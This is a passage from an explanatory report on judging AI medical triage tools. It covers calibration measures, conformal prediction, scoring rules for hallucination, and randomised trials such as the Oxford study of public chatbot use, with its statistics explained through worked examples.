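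Conditional forecasts may also be a poor guide to what experts will believe once the condition is met. Respondents to the trial survey answered after o3 had passed the virology test, yet their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, not the 1.5% of the conditional forecast. The comparison is loose because the respondents were a different mix of people and the trial survey defined the outbreak more broadly. After seeing the trial's result, they lowered their estimate to 0.2%.

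### Whether calibration carries over to unprecedented risks

Cooke's method assumes that someone who is well calibrated on seed questions will also be well calibrated on the question that matters. The assumption is reasonable when the questions are alike, as with past and future food prices. When Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical institution with their students, they found that the method reflected real expertise. Overconfidence as severe as Dr Cole's is a good reason to doubt his ranges on any subject.

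There is little evidence on whether people who forecast short-run events accurately also estimate unprecedented risks more accurately. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-run risks, so weighting them by their record would hardly have changed the group's estimate. This doesn't show that accuracy fails to carry over, because nobody knows the right answers to the long-run questions yet. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, a small difference given how widely individual estimates varied.

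Seed questions also test the wrong part of the probability scale. They show whether an expert's 5% and 95% values are sound, but the risks in question have probabilities such as 0.3% or 1.5%. By the rule of three, ruling out a true rate of 1.5% with 95% confidence would take about 200 independent forecasts of 0.3% with none of the events occurring, which would take an expert about 200 years at one forecast a year.

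Even then, the record might measure the wrong skill. Group A and group B disagreed about whether competition exercises provide much evidence about real operations, not about how wide to make a range, and questions about past cyberattacks would not have shown which group was right. The most informative seed questions would require experts to make the same inference in cases where the outcome is known. The laboratory trial was one such case, because the forecasters committed to their forecasts before they saw the result.

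A medical regulator could check experts' risk estimates against past outcomes more easily than someone studying catastrophes could. There are no past cases, for example, of an epidemic caused with the help of AI. The regulator could show her clinicians the benchmark results of earlier triage products, ask them to predict how often each one gave dangerous advice in use, and compare their answers with hospital records. But each product would provide only one or two seed questions, and a new kind of assistant might behave differently from the old ones.

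## Whether a system's own confidence can be trusted

Evaluators can check an AI system's stated probabilities far sooner than an expert's, because the system can attach one to every answer on a benchmark. If those probabilities are informative, the system can defer its doubtful cases to a person. This ability can matter more than average accuracy, and the FDA would test it along with calibration. Suppose one triage assistant gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Another gets 930 right, but 60 of its 70 mistakes are among the 200 cases on which it is least confident. Each assistant hands its 200 least confident cases to a nurse, who gets 20 of them wrong. The first assistant makes about 40 mistakes on the other 800 cases, so about 60 patients get bad advice, including the nurse's 20. The second makes 10, so 30 patients do. The less accurate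 assistant is safer in use, provided that its confidence is as informative with real patients as it was in the test.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

To draw a reliability diagram, evaluators sort a system's answers into bins by stated confidence and plot the share that were right in each bin against the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

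$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. If $p_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

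*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prefers the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. Lower scores are better, and a system with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

Each of the three assistants below gets 950 of the 1,000 triage cases right:

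| Assistant | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% on 800 cases (790 right) and 80% on 200 cases (160 right) | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| B | 99% on every case | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| C | 95% on every case | 0 | 0.048 |

Systems A and B are equally accurate, but B is overconfident. C has the best expected calibration error (ECE), although its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A has the best Brier score because that measure also rewards a system for being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

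ECE can also depend on the choice of bins. Suppose a system assigns 91% confidence to half its answers and is always right on them, and assigns 99% to the other half and is right on 90% of them. With the usual ten bins, all its answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so its ECE is zero. Narrower bins would give an ECE of 0.09 and show that its confidence is higher where its accuracy is lower. The Brier score's weakness is that it mixes calibration with accuracy. A system that is right 99% of the time and always assigns 99% confidence scores 0.01, far better than A, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish any case from any other.

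A validator therefore also needs to measure discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A's AUROC is 0.82, while B and C score 0.5, the same as chance.

### Answering only the confident cases

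In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Evaluators plot its error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it answers. If assistant A gave finer gradations of confidence, its results might look like this:

| Share of cases answered | Mistakes | Error rate | Cases passed to a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 25 | 2.8% | 100 |
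| 80% | 10 | 1.25% | 200 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.6% | 500 |

A system that withholds answers to lower its error rate also withholds good ones. At 80%, the nurse receives 160 cases that the assistant would have got right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that answered 25% of questions wrongly and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Most published AUROCs for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85, including 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions. The triage company is in a better position because its assistant starts with fewer errors and a nurse can still answer the cases it withholds, so the loss is mainly her time.

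The error rates in such a table tend to be too low if the company chose its threshold after looking at the same cases. The company should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another. Even then, 10 mistakes in 800 cases are consistent with a true rate from 0.6% to 2.3%.

### The conformal guarantee

With conformal prediction, the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of attaching a probability to one answer. For the triage assistant, the possible answers might be four levels of urgency.

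The company first takes $n$ cases with known answers that it did not use to build the assistant. For each one, it computes how badly the assistant did, for example as $s_i=1-\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$, where $\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability the assistant gave to the right answer. It sorts these scores and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as a threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated failure rate. For a new patient $x$, the set contains every urgency level $y$ for which $1-\hat p(y\mid x)\le\hat q$. The guarantee is

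$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is a new case, $Y_{n+1}$ its right answer and $C$ the set.

With 999 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, every level with a probability of at least 15% goes into the set. If the assistant gives a patient 55% for "emergency", 30% for "see a doctor today", 10% for "this week" and 5% for "stay at home", the set contains the first two.

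The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest. The guarantee holds even if the assistant is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor assistant produces larger sets, and a set containing all four levels is useless because it doesn't rule any of them out.

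The 90% is also an average over patients. If 2% of patients have an emergency, the company could meet the guarantee with sets that contain the right answer for 92% of the other patients but none of the emergencies. It could run the procedure separately for emergencies, but it would then need enough emergency cases.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Evaluators can ask a language model to state its confidence in an answer. They can also read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words), or ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. Most recent measurements use stated confidence because it works with any model and users can see it.

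ConfidenceBench has 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% every time gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Of the 15 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, was last at 0.367. One human volunteer scored 0.105 with 70.5% of answers right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the volunteer's better-calibrated confidence almost made up for the lower accuracy.

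Two studies used questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested each of six models on 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 randomly chosen questions.

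| Study | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boie and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| | GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| | GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.040 |
| | GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.119 |
| | Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 0.489 |

Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right half the time but reported an average confidence of 98.7%. GPT-5's accuracy differs by eight points between the two studies, perhaps because of differences in the choice and wording of prompts, so these figures apply to a model with a particular prompt and sample of questions.

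Calibration also varied by subject. In Boie and colleagues' study, the average ECE was 0.041 for skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Chance explains part of these figures, since a perfectly calibrated system whose confidence was always 90% would have an ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions. Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, but a system that was always right and always 90% confident would have the same ECE.

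The results are worse for open-ended text, which is closer to what a triage assistant produces. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) found almost no correlation between models' confidence and the accuracy of their explanations for patients (at most 0.124, where 1 is perfect). 16% of GPT-4o mini's explanations were wrong but presented with high confidence. On questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every model tested was overconfident and that larger models were no better.

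Token probabilities are often a better guide to accuracy than a model's stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. Brier scores, for which lower is better, ranged from 0.10 to 0.42 for stated confidence and from 0.09 to 0.35 for token probabilities, and token probabilities scored better for every model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it examined, but that information was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Evaluators can't always get token probabilities; for example, OpenAI's interface did not provide them to Tahermazandarani and colleagues for GPT-5. A regulator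 could ask the developer for them.

The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any of these and may be better calibrated, but a company can't assume that its own product is. Published evidence often won't help, because only a minority of studies report calibration, according to *Large language models in healthcare* (2026), a review of the field.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame some of this overconfidence on benchmarks. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so their choices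 favour guessing.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Let $t$ be the confidence above which the evaluator wants an answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A system with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which is true exactly when } p>t.$$

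A later version of the argument, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much the penalty matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. Their points per 100 questions under different penalties would be:

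| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −171.2 | −670.6 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but any substantial penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 or more, a system that never answered would score higher than both.

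These two models were not told about any penalty. In a separate experiment, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the scoring rule and tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still overconfident despite being told the scoring rule.

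Yona and colleagues are less optimistic about abstention. They argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, rather than by getting better at recognising what they don't know, and that models may be unable to separate their true answers from their false ones. If so, a model penalised heavily for wrong answers would have to withhold a lot of correct information. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and express its doubt honestly, so that the user can treat a wrong answer as a hypothesis to check.

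The two accounts are compatible. A better scoring rule can only make a model use information it already has about its own errors, and the gain from the safeguard suggests that GPT-5 had some it wasn't using. Hedged answers are more suitable for a nurse, who can check a hypothesis, than for a patient alone with chest pain, who may ignore the hedge.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less realistic. The right penalty also depends on how much harm an error would do. For a regulator this is an advantage, because someone has to say how bad an error is. If wrongly reassuring a patient is 99 times as bad as correctly reassuring one is good, and passing the case to a nurse counts as zero, the assistant should reassure only when it is more than 99% sure.

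### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

*CALIBER*, a 2026 paper on training models to state their confidence, cites a 2019 warning by Ovadia and colleagues that confidence estimates reliable on familiar data may fail when the data shifts. In *CALIBER*'s own tests, training models on mathematics improved their calibration on other kinds of question, but calibration on unfamiliar questions remained difficult.

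Methods that correct a model's confidence can also fail when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusted confidence using one group of languages and tested the adjustment on another. Its proposed method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for unadjusted token probabilities. But when the type of mathematics problem changed, a variant that had done well on familiar questions did worse than no adjustment. A validator who had seen only the results on familiar questions might have chosen that variant.

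A change in how common emergencies are is enough to spoil calibration. In the earlier example, the share of true alarms fell from 95% to 28% when emergencies went from half of all cases to 2%. An assistant that said "95% sure this is an emergency" would be perfectly calibrated on the benchmark but overconfident at home. If only the prevalence has changed, the company can correct the figure by converting 95% to odds of 19 to 1 and multiplying them by the new odds of an emergency, 2 to 98, which gives a probability of 28%. No such formula exists if patients also describe their symptoms differently.

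Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time. Its average reported confidence fell from 81% to 69%, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.600. GPT-4o chose the option twice as often as GPT-5, but it was confidently wrong on 42.8% of questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5. The test is somewhat unfair, because it removed only the right option and left all the details of the case in place. In another part of the study, the researchers only warned models that information might be incomplete, and the models' confidence barely changed.

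Conformal prediction has the same problem, because its guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that standard prediction sets contained the right answer too rarely when the subject changed. They got better results by giving more weight to old cases that resembled the new question.

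The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how spread out its probabilities are. Operators often change both settings after testing. On a set of exam questions, eight small models with a 90% coverage target achieved 90.2% when the settings matched those used to compute the threshold. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. In other combinations of model and test, the effect was mild or even reversed, so nobody can predict it without testing. Using the largest threshold from all the settings the company might adopt restores the guarantee for those settings, but makes the sets larger.

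### What to recheck at the place of use

If the triage assistant is well calibrated on a benchmark, a validator can infer that, on similar cases and with the same settings, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will match the reference answers. If the company also shows a selective-answering curve on fresh cases, she can infer how many mistakes deferral would catch on cases like those. She cannot assume the 90% figure holds for each kind of patient. Any errors the assistant shares with the experts who supplied the reference answers will also make its confidence look better justified than it is.

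A shadow deployment would let her start checking before anyone has marked any answers. Suppose the assistant passed 20% of benchmark cases to a nurse. If it passes on 45% of real messages, the nurses will have more than twice the expected work. If it passes on only 5%, even though real messages are vaguer than benchmark cases, it is probably failing to notice missing information.

Clinicians should then grade a random sample of the messages that the assistant would have handled alone, because its mistakes on those would reach patients. They would also need a separate sample of confirmed emergencies, to count how many the assistant confidently classed as non-urgent. The company would have to repeat these checks for groups with few examples in the benchmark, such as people writing in a second language, and after any change to the model, its instructions or its settings.

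## Controlled trials: whether scores predict results with real users

Clinicians can't tell from grading the assistant's messages how patients would respond to its advice, or whether patients would have decided just as well without it. To find out, researchers need a randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients at random to use the system or go without it. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so the system is the likely cause of any difference at the end that is too large for chance to explain.

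### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

The trial closest to the triage company's case is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford led both this trial and the review of 445 benchmarks. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the researchers recruited 1,298 people in Great Britain and gave them everyday medical scenarios from a set of ten. VentureBeat describes one about a 20-year-old student who gets a crippling headache on a night out. The scenario includes his pain when looking down, along with irrelevant details such as his recent exams. The physicians who set the reference answers all agreed that he had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and should go straight to an emergency room.

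Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the results for each model alone.

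| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse than the controls at naming a condition, and no better at deciding what to do.

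For a triage product, the right-hand column matters more than the drop from 94.9% to 34.5% that news reports of the trial usually cite. The drop in that column is much smaller because the models' own advice was wrong 44% of the time, so even a user who gave every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have sought the wrong level of care. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions but the worst at advising what to do about them, so a regulator who saw only a diagnostic score would have picked the wrong model for triage.

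### Where the information was lost

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In the chat logs of their conversations with participants, they named one in 65% to 73% of cases, and participants' final answers included one at most 34.5% of the time. The rate therefore fell by roughly 22 to 30 percentage points when participants described the scenario themselves, and by at least 30 more between the models' replies and the participants' final answers.

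Users often left out important details. One participant, whose script described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who told GPT-4o about the student's headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

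People may also tell a machine less than they would tell a doctor. DocCheck describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health*, in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache and of flu. Half believed a doctor would read their reports, and half believed an AI chatbot would. The two groups' reports differed only slightly in their usefulness for judging urgency, but the University of Würzburg presents the result as evidence that people's reluctance limits what such systems can do. Benchmark cases written by clinicians do not reflect this reluctance.

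Participants also had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions, of which participants took up about 1.33, and only about a third of those were right. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that replies often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. A model that asked better questions would get more of the relevant information from users. It might do little to help them choose among its suggestions, which depends on how clearly the model favours one answer and whether the user believes it.

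### Predicting the human results from cheaper tests

The researchers also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They started with questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical exams. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models' exam scores were higher than the results of people using the models. The size of the gap varied, and exam scores above 80% sometimes went with user results below 20%, so a regulator could not have corrected the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

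Simulated patients came closer to the results with real users, but still did much better. The researchers had a language model play the patient, with instructions to use everyday words, keep its messages short and not draw on medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for people using the same models. One likely reason is that a language model has the whole script available throughout and processes every word of the reply. The FDA has raised the possibility of companies using simulated patients as a source of test data, but on this evidence they would make a product look considerably better than it is.

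Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the comparison with the models "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written those prompts. She is right that the two conditions differ in more than whether a user is present. But experts write benchmark questions too, so a regulator reading a benchmark score has to allow for the same difference between expert and user prompts.

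The trial has other limits. Its participants were healthy people following a script, and someone in real pain might describe it more vividly or less coherently. It also used only ten scenarios. With 1,298 participants, the researchers could estimate results for those ten quite precisely, but a different ten might have produced different results. Similarly, 1,000 triage cases provide less evidence if they are variations on 200.

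### Whether newer models would do better

All three models were among the best available in late 2024, and their successors are far more capable. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the models' medical knowledge was already so good that it would be hard to improve, and that "the problem was interaction with people". A co-author who is a GP writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

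This is only a partial answer. The models alone had plenty of room to improve at choosing the right action, and a newer model may also be better at noticing what a user has left out. The Decoder notes that the trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. The trial also used the models through a programming interface, without the built-in instructions that guide a consumer chat product.

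The later study with the most similar design is a Chinese trial, whose registry record Syfrah (2025) reproduces. The organisers planned for 6,360 people, each of whom would read one of 48 scenarios, make an unaided guess, and then consult either DeepSeek's language model or a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but the record contains no results. The organisers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If hurried people do worse, excluding more of them from the DeepSeek group will bias the comparison in the chatbot's favour.

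To test how much the design of the conversation matters, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to five versions of a chat agent. One version let the user guide the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate than that version. The versions differed in their instructions, so the triage company might recover much of the first loss by having its assistant lead the interview, without waiting for a better model.

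Breda and colleagues scored the agent's five leading diagnoses but not what users concluded or did next. Every group had an AI agent, so the results can't show whether users were better off with one. The agent's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions. The reference standard covers only a small part of the sample, since 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider and clinicians reviewed 517 of those cases.

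### Trials in which AI helped

AI has done better in trials where professionals used it. The largest is the Swedish mammography trial that Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. It randomised about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan as usual. For the others, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Screening with AI found 338 of the 420 known cancers in that group (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) under the usual method. It produced no more false alarms than the usual method. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reported in January 2026.

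The percentage was higher mostly because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that radiologists had missed, numbered 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Some of the 76 were probably dangerous tumours caught early, but others might never have caused harm, as happens with prostate cancer. Finding out how many would take many more years of follow-up. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists using AI can find at least as many cancers with less work, but weaker evidence that women will live longer.

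Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool checked clinicians' notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red reserved for possible errors serious enough to interrupt the clinician. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, and the study covered 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians who graded a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI took part in the study and supplied the underlying model, so it had an interest in the result.

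That model was GPT-4o, which had not helped the public in the Oxford trial. A benchmark score for GPT-4o would have been the same in both places. The users and the way they worked with the AI were very different:

| | Oxford trial | Mammography trial | Penda study |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Member of the public | Radiologist | Primary care clinician |
| Task | Interpret symptoms and choose a level of care | Find cancer in an image | Diagnose and treat a patient |
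| What the AI received | Whatever the user typed | The complete scan | The clinician's notes |
| What the AI returned | Open-ended text | A risk score and marks on the scan | A coloured signal with an explanation |
| What the user did with it | Worked out an answer alone | Made a trained judgement | Kept or changed an existing plan |

In Sweden, nobody had to describe anything to the software, so the first loss could not occur. In Nairobi, a trained person had already questioned the patient and written down the relevant facts. Both tools also gave short outputs to people who could recognise a bad suggestion. Penda had to coach its clinicians to act on the warnings, so the study tested the software and the coaching together. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might see less benefit.

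Trained users can also benefit from an ordinary chat with a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, nearly all of whom had used language models before. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the others. The students knew which findings to mention and could judge the reply, but they were solving test cases, not treating patients.

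These trials differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. They suggest that a nurse line would be a safer first market for the triage company than patients at home. But a nurse line would need its own trial, because a nurse on the telephone has less information than a clinician in the room with the patient.

### From simulated cases to care

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft's account of a study that appeared in *Science* in October, compares the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. The physicians, who could use reference materials, did so 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

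This is a more demanding test than an exam question that lists every relevant finding, and the system's lead over physicians is large. But a simulated case includes an answer to every question, while a patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or leave before the test results arrive. The gap between simulated and human users in the Oxford trial is a reason to expect a figure below 83% in a clinic, though nobody can say how far below, since a professional there would ask many of the questions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor at the University of Surrey, made a similar distinction about a different paper in *Science*. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he praised the research but pointed out that its task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, which is different from making decisions in real time or managing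 a patient.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026) tested Google's conversational system, AMIE, with 100 patients who chatted with it in the days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, based on patients' records eight weeks later. Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, but by the rule of three, the true rate of conversations needing intervention could still be as high as about 3%. The study shows that such a service can run under supervision, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether patients did better because of it.

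Researchers also have to decide whose judgement to rely on. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used either a specialised agent or a basic chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations were not significantly correlated with the participants' own ratings. Similarly, in the Penda study, graded errors fell but patients' recovery did not measurably change. If the triage company reported only clinicians' grades, a regulator would know little about how patients had benefited from the product.

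### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Benchmarks have also overstated how much AI helps people in fields other than medicine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the uplift study whose results virologists and superforecasters had tried to predict. Novices who used language models for laboratory work did not do significantly better than those with the internet alone, even though leading models were by then outscoring human experts on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

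Only nine of the 153 novices completed the core set of tasks, four of the 77 with language models and five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better, so they might have lowered the success rate or nearly doubled it. The novices with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

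The result is good evidence against a very large effect for these people and these models, but poor evidence that language models give no help. It doesn't apply to experienced scientists or to later models. As in the Oxford trial, a written test had measured the accuracy of the model's own answers, while the outcome depended on what people managed to do with the model's help.

### How to word what a trial found

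*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for keeping claims within the evidence. They are grouped under five principles, which cover construct validity, internal validity, external validity, whether the statistics support the conclusion, and whether outsiders can check and repeat the work. For novel claims about the effect of AI, it proposes replacing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005.

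The most useful part for a regulator is a template for stating results. A claim should specify the people, the task, the AI they had access to, the effect size with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. For the Oxford trial, the claim would be roughly that among adults in Great Britain working from scripted scenarios, access to one of three chatbots from late 2024 lowered the share who named a relevant condition by at least 12.5 percentage points in a single session, compared with using their usual sources. It would still need a confidence interval. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, went further in the university's statement, saying that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". She may be right, but the trial didn't test AI in general. The same objection would apply to a company that generalised as freely from a favourable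 result.

The guidelines also cover threats to validity that are specific to AI. Researchers should fix the model version for the length of the trial, since an unannounced update would mean the results combine two versions. They should also monitor whether people in the control group use AI on their own. This is getting harder to prevent, because many people now consult chatbots by habit and search engines often put an AI-written answer at the top of the page. Some people in a future control group told to use their "usual sources" may therefore use AI, which would make the trial understate any effect, good or bad. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better, as the framework acknowledges.

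### Slow results, changing models and rare harms

The Swedish trial began enrolling women in 2021, and its full results came out in 2026. The Oxford trial was much quicker, but its results still appeared in a journal more than a year after the models were at their peak. A company that updates its assistant every few months will always be selling a version that no completed trial has tested.

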